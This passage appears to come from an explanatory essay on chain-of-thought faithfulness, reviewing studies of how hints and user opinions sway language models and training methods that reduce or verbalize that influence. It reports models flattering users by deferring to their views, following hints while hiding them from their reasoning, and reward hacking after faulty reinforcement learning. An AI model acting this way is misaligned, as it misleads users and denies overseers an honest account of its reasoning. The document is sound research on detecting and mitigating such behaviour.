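The prompt x appears only in the first factor, so a hint in the prompt can affect which questions the model asks but not how it answers them, unless a question repeats the hint.

The researchers tried this on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, with and without a user suggesting a wrong answer.

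| Method | Accuracy with no suggestion | Drop caused by the suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once, after worked examples | 79.7% | 16.6 points |
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 21.3 points |
| Simpler questions, all in one context | 85.6% | 29.1 points |
| Simpler questions, in separate contexts | 81.8% | 9.2 points |

Splitting up the question without separating the contexts made the model more likely to follow the suggestion, so the benefit seems to come from the separation. The explanation also had more influence on the answer when the contexts were separate. Inserting a mistake into it then changed the answer for 33.6% of questions, compared with 9.6% for chain of thought.

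The remaining drop of 9.2 points might occur because the suggestion affects the choice of simpler questions, or because it acts directly at the last stage, when the model sees the whole prompt again. The advantage also depends on the type of hint. When the right answer in every worked example was "A", none of the methods that used written reasoning lost more than 3 points. These results come from a single 2023 model, which sometimes wrote questions that nobody could answer without the missing context.

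According to Turpin, a more basic problem is that a model can choose a decomposition that favours a particular outcome. A model with a libertarian bias might analyse a policy using an economic theory that tends to give libertarian answers, and apply it correctly.

In the shop example, suppose the model's first question could be either "Do local shoppers compare prices?" or "Do local shoppers get home too late to visit?" The correct answer to both may be yes. If the professor's opinion makes the price question more likely, the advice can shift towards price cuts even when every answer in the list is unbiased. The same problem arises in the earlier version of the example, where the hint affected only the opening sentence and separate contexts would have left its whole effect in place.

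### Training the model to ignore the hint

Another way to reduce the hint's influence is to train it away. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, did this with GPT-3.5 Turbo:

1. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer to a question with no hint.
2. The researchers add a hint to the question, pointing to an option chosen at random.
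3. They train the model to give its original response to the hinted question.

The hint sometimes points to the right answer, so the model learns to ignore it rather than avoid the answer it suggests. Training doesn't require knowing the right answer, because the target is the model's own response without the hint.

In the notation used here, the training minimises a loss that *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) gives in general form:

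L = −Σ log p(e, y | x₁),

where x₁ is a hinted prompt, e and y are the explanation and answer that the original model gave without the hint, and the sum runs over the training examples. The loss is lowest when the model responds to x₁ as it used to respond to x₀. In the shop example, training would bring the chance of e₁ with the hint from 0.8 back towards 0.3. Because the target includes the answer as well as the explanation, training also works against the direct route. Where that route was open, it would push the chance of recommending price cuts after e₂ from 0.25 back towards 0.05.

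Chua and colleagues trained a model only on hints in which a user suggests an answer. They measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when a hint pointed to it. On new tasks, this excess fell from 23 to 3 percentage points for the trained kind of hint. For eight other biases, it fell from 43 to 27 on average. That average fell to 38 for a control model trained on its own responses to unhinted questions, so about 5 points of the trained model's 16-point drop may have nothing to do with learning to ignore hints.

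The training also reduced coherent biased arguments, which are the hardest for a reader to catch. On a set of exam questions, the share of responses that argued coherently for the wrong answer the model had been steered towards fell from 27.2% to 15.1% after training.

Its effects on the other biases varied widely. Asking "Are you sure?" made the original model abandon a right answer 50% of the time, and the trained model 17%. But swapping the order of two options changed the model's choice about half the time both before and after training. Chua and colleagues suggest this is because the prompt contained no biasing text for the model to learn to ignore. Their method also can't target this bias directly, because it needs a version of the prompt without the bias, and options always come in some order. Training also didn't make the model's answers more consistent when the researchers reworded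 a question. The model seems to have learned mainly to disregard certain kinds of added text, which is useful but leaves its reasoning far from stable across contexts.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compares training on a model's output with training its internal activity to match across prompts. Both methods reduced deference to users by similar amounts, but training on the output protected better against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to break its rules.

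Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) report a less encouraging result in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They applied Chua and colleagues' consistency training to Llama 3.1 8B, and the share of answers that followed hints it had not trained on fell from 10% to 2.5%. They then used reinforcement learning with a faulty reward that favoured the hinted wrong answers, after which the model followed hints more than 99% of the time. It mentioned the hints in only 1% of those cases, less often than a model that had not had the consistency training, because learning to ignore hints had also trained it not to discuss them.

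Consistency training also copies whatever is wrong with the unhinted response. The 0.3 in the shop example also has a hidden reason, such as a preference in the weights for arguments about prices, and training towards 0.3 preserves it. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* cites a 2026 finding by Africa and Mani that consistency training can make existing misalignment worse.

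### A proposal to train for consistency in general

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train for consistency in general instead of fixing one bias at a time. Ordinary training scores each response separately, and a deferential response may look fine until someone compares it with what the model tells a user who holds the opposite view. They propose scoring responses in groups. For two related prompts x₁ and x₂ with responses y₁ and y₂, a function φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂) is 0 if the responses are consistent and −1 if they aren't. One version of training would then maximise

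(the usual training objective) + λ · (the average of φ),

where λ sets how much consistency counts. For a user's opinion, φ would penalise the model for giving different answers to prompts that differ only in the opinion. For facts, it would penalise the model for accepting one statement and also accepting another that contradicts it.

The paper is a proposal and reports no experiments of its own. It presents earlier methods, including Chua and colleagues', as special cases. It also responds to the likely objection that choosing φ only moves the difficulty elsewhere, arguing that judging whether two responses are consistent is much easier than writing a consistent response from scratch, and that language models can do the judging. This is convincing for a hint that is plainly irrelevant. It is less convincing for the professor's opinion, because the professor might know something about shops,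 and someone has to decide whether the opinion *should* affect the advice before φ can penalise its influence.

Pres and colleagues also acknowledge that a model could satisfy φ in unhelpful ways, for instance by giving answers so cautious that they never conflict. The shop example shows another. The untrained model recommends price cuts 77% of the time with the hint and 32% without it, so a pair of responses disagrees with probability

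0.77 × 0.68 + 0.23 × 0.32 = 0.60,

and φ averages −0.60. If training removed the hint's influence completely, both rates would be 32%, but two runs would still disagree with probability 2 × 0.32 × 0.68 = 0.44. A model that always recommended price cuts would get a perfect score of 0. The score therefore favours a model that is certain over one that is merely unaffected by the hint, even when there is no good reason to be certain. Pres and colleagues suggest combining φ with rewards for helpfulness, which would do less on a question like this one, where either answer can look helpful.

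They extend the idea to consistency between what a model does and how it describes what it does. When the two don't match, either can be changed to fit the other. If a model follows the professor but describes its answer as based only on the facts about the shop, it could stop following the professor or report the influence. These two repairs correspond closely to Turpin's two approaches.

For chain of thought, their test changes the factors presented as decisive in the explanation and checks whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. This could expose a factor that is in the explanation but doesn't affect the answer. It would not expose the professor's influence, because e₁ never mentions the professor, so a tester would have no reason to remove that line.

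### Training a model to mention the hint

Turpin and colleagues developed a method that leaves the hint's influence in place and trains the model to write about it. They call it verbalization fine-tuning:

1. Llama 3.1 8B answers each question with and without a hint that points to a wrong answer.
2. If its answer doesn't change, the researchers pair the hinted question with the reasoning the model wrote without the hint.
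3. If the model switches to the hinted answer and mentions the hint, they keep its response. This almost never happened.
4. If it switches without mentioning the hint, Claude Sonnet 4 edits the reasoning the model wrote *without* the hint. The edited text now attributes the hinted answer to the hint.
5. The researchers train the model to produce these texts.

In the causal model, this changes p(e | x₁) by making explanations that mention the hint more likely. It isn't meant to make the hinted answer less likely, and the model followed hints slightly more often afterwards.

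The training used two kinds of hint: black squares marking an option, and a wrong answer that the researchers forced the model to begin with. The researchers then ran the reinforcement learning that rewards hinted wrong answers, this time adding five other kinds of hint. The figures below are averages for those five.

| Training before reinforcement learning | Mention rate, before → after | Share of all responses that followed a hint without mentioning it, before → after |
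|---|---|---|
| None | 8% → 11% | 9% → 88% |
| Consistency training | 4% → 1% | 2.5% → 99% |
| Verbalization fine-tuning | 43% → 94% | 6% → 6% |

Consistency training gave the best result when the model wasn't rewarded for following hints, but verbalization fine-tuning was far better when it was. Verbalization rose from 43% to 94% even though the reward depended only on the answer. Turpin and colleagues' explanation is that a model that already tends to mention the hints it follows earns the reward while mentioning them, and reinforcement learning then strengthens the whole response, including the mention.

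The 94% overstates how informative the mentions are. By the end of reinforcement learning, the model mentioned the hint almost every time, so a mention was little evidence of whether the hint had influenced the answer. The mentions also became vaguer. Early ones often named the answer the model would otherwise have favoured, while later ones mostly read like "I notice I have a hint that the correct answer is C." The results had been better straight after the fine-tuning, when the model avoided claiming an influence in 97% of the cases where a new kind of hint had none.

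The five other hints were new to the fine-tuning but not to the reinforcement learning. When Turpin and colleagues tested generalisation by leaving three of them out of both stages, the model still mentioned those three 74% of the time. They point out that all the hints were fairly similar, and that a model might not learn to describe an influence that would be very unusual for it to write about.

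Some of the switches the method attributes to a hint may be due to chance, as in other hint experiments that compare single runs. In the shop example, 52% of pairs would go from longer opening hours without the hint to price cuts with it (0.68 × 0.77). But if the hint had no effect, 22% would still do so (0.68 × 0.32). Roughly four in ten of the edited texts would therefore give the professor as the reason for a change that could have happened anyway.

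### Rewarding explanations that predict behaviour

Hase and Potts train models to write explanations from which a reader can predict what the model would do on a changed prompt. This penalises false claims of influence as well as omissions, which partly answers the worry, raised by Zaman and Srivastava, that training would reward any mention of a hint. Their method, counterfactual simulation training, has five steps, and they repeat steps 2 to 5 over several rounds:

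1. Make pairs of prompts. In the main version, one prompt has a hint and the other is the same question without it.
2. Have the model answer both, writing its reasoning.
3. Show a second model the hinted question with the reasoning and answer, and have it predict the answer to the unhinted question. The reasoning passes if the prediction is right.
4. Have the original model rewrite any reasoning that fails, making up to ten attempts to get it to pass.
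5. Train the model towards the reasoning that passed and away from the reasoning that failed.

For a passing text r⁺ with answer y⁺ and a failing text r⁻ with answer y⁻, the loss in the last step is

−R · log p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − 0.4 · R · log(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻ | x) + ε).

The weight R depends on whether the reasoning helped or misled the second model, compared with seeing the answer alone. The small number ε keeps the logarithm finite. Like verbalization fine-tuning, this method changes p(e | x). The training data also include the model's existing responses to the changed prompts, to keep its behaviour on those prompts from drifting.

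On questions about whether one sentence entails another, the second model at first detected 12% of the cases in which a hint had changed gpt-oss-120b's answer. After training it detected 87%, with false alarms in under 3% of the other cases. Explanations on exam questions averaged 137 words before training and 133 after, which is further evidence that lack of space isn't why they omitted hints.

In one of their examples, a woman has eaten the doughnut her husband was saving and asks whether she did wrong, adding that she thinks the answer is no. Before training, the model writes that taking it was a minor matter and answers no. After training, it writes that she was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer yes, but then adds "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answers no.

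Here the training changed the argument as well as adding a missing sentence. Before training, the user's opinion seems to have shaped the argument, whereas the trained model argues against the opinion and then openly defers to it. In the shop example, this would be like replacing some of the e₁ texts with a new explanation that argues for longer opening hours and then defers to the professor. The new text may accurately describe how the *trained* model decides, but it is much weaker evidence of how the original model decided.

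Hase and Potts tested generalisation more widely than Turpin and colleagues did. They trained on six kinds of hint and tested on six others, where the second model's score rose substantially as well. (The score combines how many influences it detects with how many false alarms it avoids.) A smaller model trained on exam questions also improved by 28 to 47 points on three other sets of questions. But there were clear limits:

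- Training barely helped with hints *against* an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, the score went from 53% to 57%, while for hints in favour of an answer it went from 34% to 72%.
- A version of the method used related questions instead of hints, for example asking about a mixture of gases instead of minerals. It improved predictions by only about 2 points, and part of this came from changes in the models' answers.
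- Training on hints didn't help with related questions, or the other way round.

A model trained to write "the user's opinion persuaded me" may not have learned to identify whatever influenced its answer. Hase and Potts conclude that this kind of training may need examples of every important type of influence, which are hard to provide for influences nobody has thought of.

### Whether models know what influenced them

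Moving causes into the text works only for causes the model can identify. Turpin noted two ways a model could identify them. It might have some access to its own processing, which he called introspection, or it might reason as an outsider would, from general knowledge that language models tend to agree with professors. Either could produce a correct report, but the second would fail for causes that outsiders don't know about.

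To test whether a model knows things about itself that other models don't, researchers can compare its account of itself with an account from another model that has the same information. Hase and Potts cite a 2024 experiment by Binder and colleagues in which models predicted their own outputs more accurately than other models could. In 2026, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found a much smaller advantage: explanations from other families of models were about nine tenths as useful for prediction as the model's own.

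Hase and Potts also found that prompting can help without any training. When they described their prediction test to Qwen3-235B and asked for reasoning that would pass it, the model's explanations became noticeably better at revealing the influence of hints. They take this to suggest that chat models can to some extent tell whether a hint is decisive. Their training still did 25 points better than the best prompt they tried.

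Other researchers have trained models to describe themselves. In 2025, Plunkett and colleagues trained models to report the preferences behind their choices between options such as imaginary flats. Pres and colleagues describe work from the same year in which models learned to explain how their output would change if researchers altered their internal states. These experiments have an advantage over hint tests because researchers can check each report against a known preference or a measured change. But the models were trained to answer these questions, and a reader usually wants to know about a cause that nobody has trained the model to report.

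Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to explain its answers, but it cited users' opinions almost as often when those opinions hadn't affected its answer as when they had. The models in the two training studies above were much better at leaving out hints that hadn't mattered, at least before reinforcement learning.

The difference may be due to the order of writing. Karvonen and colleagues' model explained an answer it had already given, so its report could be correct only if it identified something that had already influenced that answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so a report in it can influence the answer. Once a model has written "I will go with the professor's view", it will probably answer as the professor would, which makes the report correct without requiring any insight into the model's own workings.

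Researchers could test this by deleting the sentence and having the model continue without it. If the model still followed the professor, the sentence described an influence that existed anyway, but if it stopped, the sentence was part of the influence. The difference matters less to the shop owner than to researchers, because either way she can see from the text that the advice depends on the professor.

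### A report has a cause of its own

Suppose the model now writes, "I argued for price cuts because the professor favours them." This sentence becomes part of the explanation e, so the hidden reason is now whatever caused the model to write the longer text. A second sentence could explain why the model wrote the first, but something would have caused that sentence too. However many sentences the model adds, the text as a whole still has a cause outside it.

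Training can produce a true report and a false one in the same words. Model C, from the earlier version of the shop example, argues for price cuts whenever the prompt mentions the rival shops, and model H does so whenever the prompt mentions the professor. Suppose careless training has taught both to give the professor as their reason whenever the professor is mentioned. Given a prompt that mentions both the rivals and the professor, they write identical texts and give identical answers, but only H's report is true. Asking each model whether its report was honest would only produce more text, which training could also have made identical.

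No text can therefore guarantee its own accuracy. But a report like this also implies what the model would do on other prompts, and anyone who can run the model can check that. Without the professor's line, H recommends longer opening hours and C still recommends price cuts. This check compares answers across prompts instead of relying on the model's account of itself, so it doesn't restart the regress. Predict-select-verify similarly checks a stated reason by running the predictor on the selected words alone. Counterfactual simulation training builds such checks into training, where an explanation passes only if it leads to a correct prediction of the model's behaviour.

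The check takes several runs if the model samples its text. If the professor's opinion raises the chance of recommending price cuts from 32% to 77%, the earlier formula gives about 16 runs per condition. These runs would show that the opinion matters in general, but not that it was necessary in the particular run the owner read.

Even an unreliable report can reduce the number of runs an experiment needs. Testing 20 details of a prompt for a rise from 10% to 20% took about 4,200 runs. If the report gives one detail as the cause, testing that detail takes about 400. If the result contradicted the report, the owner would still learn not to rely on the model's reports about prompts like hers.

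Researchers can't check every report this way, but they can check a random sample. If all 300 reports in a sample were correct, researchers could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the model's reports were wrong, assuming the checks were reliable. This confidence applies only to the kinds of prompts in the sample. Hase and Potts' trained model would have done well in an audit that used only hints in favour of an answer, but that audit would have missed how poorly the model reported hints against one.
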